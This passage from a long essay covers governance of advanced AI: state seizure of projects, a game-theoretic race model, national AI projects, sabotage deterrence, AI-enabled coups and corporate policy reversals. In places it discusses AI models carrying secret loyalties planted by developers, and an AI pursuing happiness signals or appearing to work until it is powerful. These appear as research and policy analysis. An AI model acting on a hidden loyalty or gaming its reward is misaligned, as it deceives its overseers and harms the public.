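The reasoning works only for people who accept that they might be wrong. Yudkowsky excluded people who just wanted to own the world and project teams too careless to doubt themselves, partly because he expected such people to fail technically and kill everyone, whatever they intended. He wrote that he didn't know whether the remaining projects would have anything to fight over. He knew of at most one project that met his standard of moral caution.

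Even if CEV is a fair goal, a government has to trust that the AI really has it. Officials would see a small group of programmers who said their unfinished machine would serve everybody, and a rival state's officials would be more suspicious. Both would have reason to take over the project before it was finished, if only to check. Yudkowsky's later summary, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, recommends CEV only to someone extremely confident of being able to give an AI such a complicated goal. The builders of a first, poorly understood AGI would not have that confidence, and they are the people a state would be most likely to interrupt.

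### Hibbard's objection and the Davida case

Hibbard (2005) made a version of this criticism in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, complaining that the proposal discounted politics before the singularity. He found it hard to imagine SIAI finishing ahead of Google, IBM, Microsoft, the US Department of Defense and the Japanese government. If it did, he wrote, the US government would "simply take over their project" and threaten SIAI's staff with prison if they continued or published their work. He thought officials might first offer the group a chance to cooperate, provided its members could get security clearances.

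Hibbard's evidence was the case of George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee who applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977. Hibbard described Davida's treatment as exactly what SIAI should expect, but the case supports only part of the prediction. The government put a secrecy order on the invention, which stopped Davida from discussing it, but did not take over his research, and it withdrew the order within months after protests. Hibbard himself noted that a flood of publications on cryptography followed and that the government more or less gave up trying to suppress them. The state quickly silenced a researcher when it saw a threat to its codebreaking, but it could not hold back a field that many people could work in. A single project far ahead of the others would be easier to control.

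Hibbard also asked what would happen if a CEV system failed to find agreement and shut itself down. The shutdown would be safe in itself, but it would not prevent others from building a superintelligence by another method. SIAI would then need political help to stop them, even though it had advised its supporters to ignore politics. Hibbard doubted it would get that help, because voters would be enjoying the benefits of smarter machines.

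His alternative was regulation, but that would give more power over AI to the government he expected to seize it. He could answer that a democracy with public rules and an informed electorate is less dangerous than one that suddenly discovers an AGI and acts in secret.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* later repeated the prediction of seizure in more general terms. It says the US military would at some point confiscate a private project from a company such as Google or Goldman Sachs, unless the military was already ahead in secret. The essay allows for exceptions if the takeoff came before officials realised what was happening, or if the developers stayed hidden or moved to a country that would protect them. Many on SL4 expected a hard takeoff, which is the first of these exceptions, so the people most worried about a sudden AGI had somewhat less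 reason to worry about a state seizing it in time.

### Why AI might be harder to control than nuclear weapons

Vinge had assumed that competition would defeat any ban. Carl Shulman, a researcher at SIAI, examined this assumption in *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009). He noted that defenders of this view sometimes pointed to the failures of nuclear non-proliferation, and discussed how thinking software would differ from nuclear weapons.

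Shulman and Armstrong (2011) argued that a rapid acceleration of AI research could upset the balance between leading powers. They did not expect drones or other automated weapons to do so, since a country that was slightly behind could still deter an attack with older weapons, including nuclear ones. But if one state's AIs began designing better AIs, rivals only a few months behind might find themselves many generations of technology behind, and the leader might then be able to disarm them safely. Delays of at least that length are common; the first five nuclear powers first tested bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. Shulman and Armstrong concluded that states would have strong incentives both to push research forward and to take control of any system that could accelerate it this much, which implies that a race makes seizure more likely.

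They thought states had more to gain from an AI treaty than from a nuclear one. A new nuclear power does not usually endanger the whole world, but an AI accident could, even though the benefits of winning the race would go mostly to the winner. But an AI treaty would be harder to enforce. Bomb-making requires rare materials and large, recognisable equipment, whereas they believed AI research needed only skilled people and computers. Inspectors would have to monitor scientists and machines across entire countries, and a state that cheated successfully might become too powerful to punish.

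The comparison with computers has since become less discouraging, because a superintelligence project may need a data centre that draws a gigawatt of power, which is hard to hide. Inspectors would still struggle to tell what the data centre was being used for, or to detect a better training method that needed less power.

### A mathematical model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned the worry about safety into a simple model. Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

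A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, capabilities are widely spread, so skill matters more and a team gains little by skimping on safety.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Suppose one of n teams cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Each extra win is worth se, because the team replaces a rival's success with its own, and either AI works with probability s. The total gain is therefore εse/µ. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the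 risk of disaster, for an expected loss of ε/n. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at s = µ/(en). If that figure is 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety.

For two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2, the formula gives a safety level of s = 1 when they have no information, so there is no risk. If each team knows only its own capability c, the equilibrium is s = c/2, so weaker teams take more risk. The stronger team has an average capability of 4/3, which gives an average safety level of 2/3 and a one-in-three chance of disaster. If both capabilities are public, the stronger team wins, but its safety level can't exceed its lead, because otherwise its rival could overtake it by taking no precautions. The risk then averages 5/12, or about 42%.

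For example, if two teams have capabilities of 1.6 and 1.2 and no information, the stronger team wins with complete safety. If it knows only its own capability, it chooses s = 0.8 and runs a 20% risk. If it also knows how close its rival is, it lowers s to 0.4 and runs a 60% risk.

More information does not always hurt. With capabilities of 1.8 and 0.3, a leader that knew the gap would take full precautions, while one that knew only its own strength would run a 10% risk. On average, though, public information is worse in this example because a close race is enough to cause trouble. When capabilities are private, a large risk requires the winner to be weak, which means that every team must be weak. The formulas give these risks of disaster for other settings:

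| Teams and conditions | No capabilities known | Each knows its own | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, less enmity (e = 0.5, µ = 2) | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, skill matters less (e = 1, µ = 1) | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always reduces the risk. Adding teams usually increases it, but can reduce it when capabilities are private and skill matters a lot, because the best team is then less likely to be weak.

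These results depend heavily on the model's assumptions about safety. Precautions always slow a team down, at a fixed rate, and never make the AI more useful to its owner. The first AI settles everything, so a careful team that finishes second achieves nothing. Teams cannot steal from or sabotage each other or sign an enforceable agreement, and no regulator watches them. The model also excludes enmity above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, although some governments at war might feel that way. Nobody has measured e or µ for a real state, so the percentages illustrate the logic and are not forecasts.

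The finding about information is also limited to knowledge of how capable rivals are. It is not an argument against letting rivals inspect each other's precautions, which might help them agree to keep those precautions in place.

The model does help answer whether nationalising AI would make a race safer, though it was not designed to. Suppose five companies with public capabilities become two national projects, and µ stays at 2. The number of teams falls, but enmity probably rises, since governments may fear a foreign victory more than companies fear losing a market. If the companies' enmity was 0.5 and the states' is 1, the risk falls slightly, from 45% to 42%. If the companies' enmity was only 0.25, the risk rises from 27% to 42%. So a government that takes over its companies to end a reckless domestic race could create a more dangerous race between states.

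### The case for a state project

By 2024 some people were recommending what the early writers had feared. In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that superintelligence could arrive before the end of the decade and that the US government would get involved as officials realised what was at stake. That November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI. It wanted Congress to provide money and long-term contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and did not ask the government to confiscate anything.

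The most detailed case came from *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI. Harris and Harris spent a year studying how such a project could work and interviewed more than 100 people, including AI researchers, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators. Their main argument is about espionage. They believe Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading US laboratory. One researcher told them people at his laboratory joked that it was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because so much of its work was probably being spied on.

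They add that US agencies may not spy on American companies, while China's can. The Chinese government might therefore learn of an American company's latest advances before US national security agencies do, which would make an American lead worth little. A company can't easily solve this problem by itself, because strong security slows research and costs money, and a company that invests in it may fall behind one that doesn't. Secure buildings and chips also take years to produce, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious will be too late.

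Much of this evidence comes from anonymous interviews, so outsiders cannot check how extensive the penetration is. There are also public cases, including a former Google engineer who stole AI trade secrets and passed them to Chinese firms. The argument is weakest in assuming that a state project would keep its secrets. Shulman and Armstrong pointed out that the Soviet Union's 1949 bomb benefited from extensive espionage inside the Manhattan Project, the most famous precedent for such a project. A government project might still be more secure than a technology company.

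The second argument for state control is public accountability. If a superintelligence would give its owner enormous power, the owner should arguably be a government that voters can remove, rather than executives whom almost nobody chose. A legislature can question officials and cut off their funds, and courts can order them to stop. Harris and Harris do not assume these checks would be enough, because nobody designed them for such a concentration of power. They want something like the nuclear chain of command, so that no person or group can use the technology unchecked, and a plan for eventually sharing its benefits with the public.

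Nuclear command is an odd model for that purpose because, although it gives civilians firm control over the armed forces, a US president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement. Under the same arrangement, one person would control a superintelligence. Secrecy is a further problem, since the measures that keep out foreign spies also keep out journalists and most legislators. A state project would need overseers with clearances, technical knowledge, the power to stop work, and sources of information independent of the project's leaders.

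Harris and Harris leave open whether the government should nationalise laboratories or hire them under contract. State control could therefore take forms other than outright seizure, which would probably involve emergency laws such as the Defense Production Act.

### Sabotage as a reply to a state project

The proposals above treat a national project mainly as something to protect. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang asked how rivals would react to it. Their 2025 paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, argues that a state close to superintelligence would threaten other states whether or not it kept control of the system. An AI Safety Newsletter article, also titled *Superintelligence Strategy*, explains that the state could undermine its rivals' security if it kept control, and everyone's if it lost control. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project, for example with cyberattacks,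 or threaten to. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang named this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and hoped that the threat alone would deter an attempt at dominance.

This changes the race because a team that is behind can now slow the leader down, whereas in the model by Armstrong and colleagues it can only take more risks. But it has to know that the leader is close, and in the model, knowing rivals' capabilities made races more dangerous. A state that guesses wrongly might attack an ordinary data centre, or wait too long. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied to critics that capable nations would probably threaten sabotage in any case, and that the right stabilising measures could make the standoff safer. If they are right that nations would threaten sabotage anyway, a publicly announced Manhattan Project would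 be an obvious target. Harris and Harris want the US project to disrupt adversaries' similar projects from the start, which would give those adversaries another reason to strike first.

Specialists disagree about whether the race itself is the main danger. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, considers whether the greater risk comes from the uncertain period before AGI, and whether AGI would upset the nuclear balance or mainly make destructive abilities more widely available. If the greater risk comes before AGI, and AGI would mainly spread destructive abilities, winning the race would protect a country much less than supporters of a national project expect.

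### Ruling without other people's cooperation

Shulman and Armstrong warned that a country with a monopoly on such an AI might use it to make its position permanent, possibly leading to lasting totalitarianism. They were thinking of one nation's power over others. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group might take power within a country, including an established democracy.

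Davidson and colleagues warn that obedient machines could let a leader carry out a coup without the consent of soldiers, police and officials. They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace people with AI systems that are openly loyal to him personally. Someone involved in building the systems could give them a secret loyalty, and the armed forces might adopt them without noticing. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design.

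Such a coup would depend on AI that can replace people across most government and military work, including jobs that require physical force. No one has yet carried one out. The argument applies even if nobody wants to become a dictator when the project begins. A president could adopt loyal AI systems in an emergency, for reasons that seem good at the time, and later nobody may be able to take them away.

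Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers check their models for secret loyalties, that more than one body have access to the most powerful capabilities, and that military AI follow the law rather than a particular person. These measures are hard to reconcile with a single secret project. Several independent developers could check each other's systems, and a government that bought from all of them would be less exposed to a hidden loyalty in any one system. But having several developers also means having more teams in the race, which usually raises the risk of an accident in Armstrong and colleagues' model. A single project might reduce this conflict if rival institutions held separate powers to inspect it and shut it down.

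The coup argument applies to companies as well as governments. A chief executive with sole access to the best AI would not need to win an election or command an army beforehand, and could secretly build loyalty to themselves into systems that the government later bought. Keeping the state out of a project therefore removes one possible usurper, but the executive who controls the AI could still seize power.

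## The argument that private funding is no safer

A company can damage an AI even if no one there is planning a coup. In his June 2002 post on military AI, Yudkowsky said that a commercial sponsor who wanted a docile tool could stunt a Friendly AI just as an army could. He thought the danger arose wherever developers are "responsible to a higher authority that cares about X more than the Singularity".

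A general might want to win a war, and a shareholder might want a profit next year. Replacing military funding with private funding changes what the sponsor wants, but not its power to overrule the researchers. Any funder should therefore be judged by whether it can overrule them and how often its interests would tempt it to do so. Yudkowsky advised watching "the researcher's right to be honest and the AI's right to grow up". By his reasoning, a military grant that protected both would be safer than a commercial contract that protected neither.

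The same test applies to nonprofits. SIAI lived on donations, and a donor who cares about a particular issue can stop giving over it. An institute with hundreds of small donors is harder to pressure than one with a single large backer, but it can still be pressured.

Yudkowsky claimed that private sponsors can do the same kind of harm as military ones, not that they are equally likely to. That same month, he had predicted that attempts to slow AI would hold back companies before armed forces. He evidently thought companies were easier to restrain from outside, which matters a great deal if they misbehave.

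### Hibbard's case for a political process

Hibbard also thought companies and governments were alike, but he drew a different conclusion. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, which he posted to SL4 on 9 May 2003, he said that whoever builds an AI will give it their own values (Hibbard 2003). A corporation's AI would value profit and a government's would value political and military power, whatever their researchers preferred.

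He did not expect well-meaning researchers to prevent this, because their ideas would reach wealthy organisations through publication, employment or sale, unless a government seized them first. The most powerful AIs would run on $5 billion computers, not the $5,000 machines on researchers' desks. He thought the dangerous ones would be those able to form close personal relations with huge numbers of people. His 2003 description fits a chatbot in a large data centre well.

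Hibbard also complained that SIAI's guidelines used words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without rigorous definitions, so a company could define them to suit itself and still claim to have followed the guidelines. He wanted a public movement strong enough to make governments regulate AI much as they already regulated cars, household chemicals and pollution, with an agency to monitor AI development.

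He was attacking a passage of *Creating Friendly AI*, numbered 4.2.1 in the edition he read. In it, Yudkowsky argued that the existing safeguard was that "the most advanced projects will have the brightest AI researchers", who were most likely to solve the problem. He argued that Congress or a committee would enforce whatever sounded most plausible to it. Every proposal Yudkowsky had heard was for some unbreakable restraint on the machine, like those in Isaac Asimov's robot stories, and he thought such restraints would fail.

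He acknowledged that a review board no better than the average researcher could still help if there were so many leading projects that at least one was less competent than the board. But the board would also impose its ideas on all the other projects, and he expected the harm to them to outweigh the benefit.

Yudkowsky's other objection was that an inspector might be able to check that a project used certain design features, but not whether its programmers had been honest with themselves when they explained their morals to the AI. He compared this to a law requiring modular code, which is code divided into clean, independent parts. Programmers who didn't understand the idea would write code that only looked modular. He did not believe any law could both be verifiable in court and guarantee a Friendly AI, so he preferred informal pressure from people who were free to judge a project's progress.

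The objection about proof is serious. The point about the brightest researchers is much weaker, and Yudkowsky's post from a year later undermines it, because the researchers' brilliance doesn't help if a sponsor can order them to cripple an AI.

Yudkowsky replied to Hibbard the next day that few people want to destroy the world and that the real danger was someone doing it by accident. He called the goals Hibbard described "small and mean". He thought anyone who tried to build an AI around profit or military power would understand too little about minds to control the result. He said people fighting over what values to give an AI were "fighting over who gets to commit suicide", because such builders would never rule the world but might destroy it if they had enough computing power.

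He then listed six assumptions he thought Hibbard was making, all of which he rejected. Among them were that AIs are tools that amplify their users' goals, that there will be no hard takeoff, and that a government worker can look at a design and tell whether it is safe. He was willing to leave a program to ordinary politics if it had large social effects but couldn't rapidly improve itself. He answered the concern about wealthy organisations buying up research by saying that SIAI was a nonprofit and that he was not for sale at any price.

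Hibbard denied making several of these assumptions. He said he had never claimed that building a safe AI would be easy, and he agreed that regulation might fail. But officials already regulated the design and operation of nuclear plants, and Americans had decided through their political process to stop building new ones. He repeated that an AI built to maximise profit might empower its owners at everyone else's expense, and that one built for military victory might kill many people.

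The two men disagreed about whether a selfish owner could succeed. Hibbard feared that such an owner would get what he wanted, while Yudkowsky expected him to lose control of the AI. Today's AI companies have made models that mostly follow instructions without the deep theory of morality that Yudkowsky thought necessary. That favours Hibbard's view for present-day AI, but we can't infer from it whether the same methods would work on a superintelligence. Experiments on emergent misalignment also show that a small amount of training can still change a model far more than its developers intended.

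### One specific regulation

On 26 May, Yudkowsky asked Hibbard to "Name one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable", that would improve the chances of a safe singularity if the government tried to enforce it. He said that no supporter of AI regulation had yet met this challenge.

Hibbard answered three days later, after warning that he had no practical experience of politics or law enforcement. His rule covered any machine that learns and can perform at least N mathematical operations a second. He guessed that N should be about 10¹⁵, and he would have exempted harmless learning systems case by case. A machine covered by the rule must start with human happiness as its only reward. A separate program, trained by experts on human behaviour, would supply the reward by recognising happiness in people's faces, voices and body language.

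He proposed two ways to enforce the limit. In the strict version, only a government project could build learning machines above the limit. It would resemble the Manhattan Project, with contractors, competing designs and reviews overseen by the National Academies of science and engineering. In the milder version, the government would also license outside projects and put inspectors in their design teams. The designers would have to convince the inspectors that they complied.

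To find illegal projects, Hibbard would have started with the chips, which are used everywhere but made in far fewer places. Any chip above a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of N would detect when it was part of a large cluster working on one problem, and would stop unless the cluster had an inspection certificate. Police would recruit informers, since AI projects need many people, and people feud and take bribes. Treaties would forbid military use of learning machines above the limit, with inspections by a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

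Much of this has held up better than the number. A single high-end AI chip can now perform more than 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, the kind used in AI, so the rule would cover even one processor. Hibbard knew of this weakness. He listed surprises that might upset his plan, including Goertzel's Novamente project reaching human-level intelligence with 10¹¹ operations a second and Saddam Hussein buying a million PlayStation 2s. But chips are still the part of AI that governments find easiest to track, and the United States now restricts their export.

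Yudkowsky attacked the happiness rule the same day. In an exchange that Hibbard posted with his own answers, Yudkowsky objected that an AI could satisfy the rule with a drug, or with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" with happy faces. He argued that the AI would appear to work until it had the power to replace people with mannequins. He added that Congress could not understand how little it knew.

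Hibbard replied that an intelligent system would learn what happiness involves, including family, freedom and meaningful work. He wrote that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. He said people would have to decide for themselves whether to trust their elected representatives or SIAI.

Yudkowsky made the stronger argument about the rule. A system rewarded for signs of happiness may come to understand what its makers meant and still pursue the signs. This also supports Yudkowsky's prediction about Congress, because even a computer scientist who had thought about the subject for years made a first attempt with a flaw that could kill everyone.

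But the flaw is in the reward, and licences, chip tracking and inspectors could be used to enforce a different safety standard. The inspectors would even help with the worry Yudkowsky raised in 2002, because someone outside the sponsor's chain of command would be present if the sponsor ordered the researchers to suppress an AI's objections.

In *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hibbard (2006) later asked whether SIAI intended to build an AI first and "take over the world before governments have time to react". If not, he asked, how would anyone enforce its design except through government? A private group that relies on finishing first is taking part in the race, whatever its motives.

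### Goertzel's AI without an owner

Goertzel's answer is to have no higher authority. He told the podcast host Liron Shapira in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER* (2026) that, soon after the web appeared, he decided an AI should run on machines all over the world, coordinating "with no central owner or controller". His model was the internet's addressing system, which also spreads its work over many machines.

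Goertzel's own early work did have sponsors. Shapira said in his introduction that SIAI had paid for some of it, and Goertzel did not correct him. Goertzel also recalled a talk that Yudkowsky gave at Webmind, Goertzel's first AI company, about why its staff should stop their work. Yudkowsky preferred this kind of informal pressure to law, but Goertzel went on trying to build an AGI.

He has since looked for funding that gives funders less control over the work. SingularityNET, which he has run since 2017, sold digital tokens to the public and kept a reserve to pay programmers. It later merged with other projects, and their joint token had a market value of $541 million at the time of the interview. He is also launching OpenBGI (Open Beneficial General Intelligence), with a for-profit and a nonprofit arm. Each is to have its own money and staff, under agreements meant to stop the business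 from overpowering the nonprofit once there is an AGI to sell. He said OpenAI should have been set up this way.

Goertzel told Shapira that companies train a model, freeze it and sell it until the next version is ready. He thinks this makes sense for a firm in a hurry to sell products but will not lead to AGI. He said companies also neglect creativity because "You don't need much creativity to make money." DARPA did something similar in the 1980s, when it tied each line of AI research to a military application. In both cases the sponsor decides which problems people work on, without having to overrule the researchers.

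Removing an AI's owner creates other problems. If nobody can order an AI to stop behaving morally, perhaps nobody can order it to stop misbehaving either. An army could copy open-source code and run a private version under its own commanders. Token holders are a kind of shareholder, with an interest in the token's price. Goertzel himself said that there can be bad decentralised things. He also said he would speed up all AI research if he could, because he thinks he can reach advanced AI before the big companies and the Chinese government, but every competing team has a reason to believe that about itself.

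Computing power is probably the biggest obstacle. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay on who will control AI, points out that AI has become more capable by using more computing, data and electricity, so systems are moving into ever larger data centres instead of spreading out. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described a "country of geniuses in a data center", and the essay asks whether the company that owns the building or the AI itself rules that country. Goertzel hopes to use server farms and to pool the processors in everybody's phones and laptops. He doesn't expect to raise as much money as OpenAI or Anthropic, and he admits his projects need a lot more computing power than they have.

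### Public ownership

Another way to deal with a selfish owner is to make the public the owner. According to Cappelletti and Kim (2026), Bernie Sanders, an independent US senator, proposed in June 2026 that the public take a 50% stake in companies such as OpenAI and hold the stock in a public wealth fund. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, privately arranged to meet him soon after the announcement.

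Goertzel's general objection to central owners would apply to a government fund as much as to a founder. Supporters see government control as an advantage. According to the People's Policy Project (2026), a left-wing think tank, Sanders gave three reasons for the plan: AI companies trained their models on work that everyone else produced, the public would share in the gains, and voting shares would let the government steer companies' decisions in a socially useful direction.

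The last of these is a power to override a company's decisions. It would be useful if a company wanted to cut safety work and the public's representatives voted against the cut. But the representatives could also vote to make a company drop its objections to a military contract, and the government would then be both customer and part-owner.

*Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), an essay on the security writer Bruce Schneier's website, warns that a government that profits from AI companies has a reason to clear away regulations, suppress their competitors and push people to use AI whether or not it suits them. Public ownership would give the state a shareholder's interest in profit on top of its own interests, and weaken the regulator Hibbard was counting on.

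The idea has attracted some unexpected people. Ma (2026) reported that Donald Trump hinted he liked the idea of federal stakes in AI companies. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, opposed Sanders's bill but conceded that it appealed to many people, including conservatives.

### Google's pledge on weapons

In 2003, there was little evidence of what private developers would do under pressure. There is more now, and the longest record is Google's.

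In 2017 Google began helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, reports that thousands of employees signed a petition against it in April 2018 and that dozens resigned in May. Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments* puts the number of signatures above 4,000. Google indicated that it would not renew the contract, and a few days later, on 7 June, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of AI principles.

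Google called these "concrete standards that will actively govern our research" and listed four kinds of AI that it would not design or deploy:

- Technologies likely to cause overall harm, although it might proceed where the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.
- Weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people or directly help others to do so.
- Surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.
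- Anything whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

It would continue to work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

The weapons clause was narrower than it looked, and might not have ruled out Project Maven, the project that prompted the pledge. Software that picks out vehicles in drone footage doesn't injure anybody, and whether it "directly" helps someone else to do so depends on what the footage is for. Google would decide such questions itself, and CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* noted that Pichai did not specify how anyone would hold the company to its principles.

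Google dropped the pledge in February 2025. *Responsible AI*, a post by senior executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, replaced the principles with three broad "tenets" about innovation, responsibility and collaboration, and left out the list of things Google would not build.

Manyika and Hassabis gave several reasons. AI had grown from a niche research subject into something billions of people use. Governments and international bodies, including the G7, had published frameworks that companies could follow. They also described a "global competition taking place for AI leadership", which they thought democracies should win. They wanted companies and governments that shared democratic values to work together on AI that "supports national security". They said Google would still weigh benefits against risks and stay consistent with international law and human rights.

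They did not explain why any of this required dropping the promise about weapons. When a reporter asked, a Google spokesperson pointed to the post, which, as Fortune (2025) observed, did not mention the old promises. In a letter to the company published by his office, Senator Edward Markey complained that the closest the post came to acknowledging the change was a commitment to "pursue AI responsibly". A year later, Google (2026) said only that it had updated the principles to reflect its latest understanding of AI's opportunities and risks.

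Google loosened its rules a few weeks after Pichai attended Trump's inauguration. The timing doesn't prove that it was giving in to the new government, and it had reasons of its own to want defence work. Governments use national rivalry to argue for military AI, and Google, a private company, gave the same rivalry as a reason for the change.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI made a similar change faster and more quietly. Until January 2024, its usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses. OpenAI then removed those words but kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons or harm people. A spokesperson said some national-security uses fitted the company's mission, such as its work with DARPA on tools to secure open-source software. Few people would object to that example, but OpenAI now had to judge military uses one at a time instead of ruling out a whole category of customer.

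Anthropic's reversal concerned safety rather than military work. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to what the model by Armstrong and colleagues predicts for selfish teams that know how capable the others are, where the leader takes only as much precaution as its lead allows. Anthropic was founded by people worried about AI safety, and it reached this position without anyone taking it over.

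These three cases are well known because the companies reversed their promises, so we can't use them to estimate how often companies keep their promises. They do show that a company that makes a promise alone can also end it alone. Google's staff and customers had no vote on the 2025 change. The executives who could bind the company in 2018 could also release it from its promise, and Yudkowsky had warned about this power to override.

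### Where states and companies differ

There is a good case that private funding is safer. Google gave up a military contract because its employees objected, and Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026. It is hard to imagine a military laboratory doing either. Engineers who disapprove of a company's project can also resign and work for a rival, without the risk of prison that a soldier takes by walking out.

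This protection depends on companies needing their staff. In 2018 AI researchers were scarce, and Google could not easily replace the ones who left. If AI systems take over more of the research, staff petitions will have less influence, for the same reason that a coup becomes easier when machines can do the work of soldiers.

Competition between suppliers stops any single company from dictating terms to the public, but it also means that a refusal rarely stops the work. The Pentagon continued Project Maven with other contractors after Google left. A company that refuses knows that a less careful rival may get the money. A government that buys from several developers can also more easily insist on "any lawful use", a contract term that prevents a developer's usage policy from ruling out any legal purpose.

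The clearest difference between states and companies is that states have the power to compel. A researcher can refuse a company's offer of more money, as Yudkowsky promised to, but a government can order him to keep his invention secret and threaten him with prison, as happened with Davida's encryption device. Private laboratories also answer to a government that may be able to compel them, however independent their owners are, so private funding often adds a second authority to the state's instead of replacing it.

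Companies and militaries both keep secrets, but militaries can conceal more. Companies hide their methods and make staff sign confidentiality agreements, yet the Google petition became public within weeks, and journalists could quote the principles that followed. A classified programme can conceal its existence as well as its methods. If Project Maven had been secret, most of the people who signed the petition would never have known about the project.

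Companies compare least favorably with governments on outside oversight. A democratic government has to face voters, courts and a legislature that controls its budget. A private developer faces regulators only if there is a law for them to enforce. Otherwise it gets letters like Markey's, which it can answer vaguely. Hibbard was right that elected government is the only sponsor the public can remove. But that advantage exists only if the public can see what the government is doing, and military AI is the work it is most likely to classify.

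## Rules that US defence and intelligence agencies set for their own AI

The US Department of Defense issued its first policy on autonomous weapons in 2012, eleven years after Wales and Rogers argued about intelligent machine guns on SL4. The Pentagon and the White House have since written several more sets of rules for military and intelligence AI. Most are executive policy, so the officials who have to follow them can also rewrite them. The rules mainly aim to keep a person responsible for the use of force and to ensure that the machine works as expected. They hardly address Yudkowsky's worry about what a sponsor would do to an AI that raised moral objections.

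### Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012, is still the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons. The Pentagon revised it in January 2023. Kahn's *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (2023) judged that the revision clarified the policy without changing it much. The revised text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. That phrase has never had a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

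How much review a weapon gets depends on its category. An autonomous weapon, such as a drone that circles an area and attacks any radar it finds, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator once it is activated. It still counts as autonomous if someone is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon, such as a missile that homes in on a ship an officer chose, engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

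Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon twice unless it is exempt. Before formal development begins, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. Before the military fields the weapon, the same group must approve it again, with the under secretary for acquisition in place of the under secretary for research and engineering. The reviewers consider whether operators can exercise judgement, whether the weapon will stay within the area and time its commander intended, how it performs in realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, and whether it is legal. A weapon that can't complete an attack as its commander intended must stop or get further instructions from an operator.

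Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are supervised autonomous systems that defend bases and crewed ships or vehicles against sudden attacks, such as incoming missiles. The directive does not apply to cyber weapons. The deputy secretary of defense can waive most of the review, but not the legal part, "in cases of urgent military need" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop". The Washington think tank CSIS made this point before the revision, in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. Rogers predicted in 2001 that humans would still pull the trigger, but US policy does not require it. The person exercising judgement may be the commander who sends the weapon out, with nobody watching the target when the weapon fires.

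It is unclear whether the senior review has ever stopped or changed a weapon. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed the review, which meant either that nobody had proposed a weapon of the kind it covers or that the department had granted waivers. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), a defence official refused to comment on individual weapons at a briefing for campaigners in January 2023.

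How weapons are classified may be part of the explanation. Just Security points out that some weapons can now operate fully autonomously, but the armed forces field them as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". Such a weapon can avoid the review because of how commanders plan to use it. If they later change the plan, the weapon should need a review, but someone inside the department would have to raise the matter.

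### The ethical principles and the 2026 strategy

For AI in general, the Pentagon relies on softer rules. In February 2020 Mark Esper, then defence secretary, adopted five ethical principles that cover all its AI, in combat or not:

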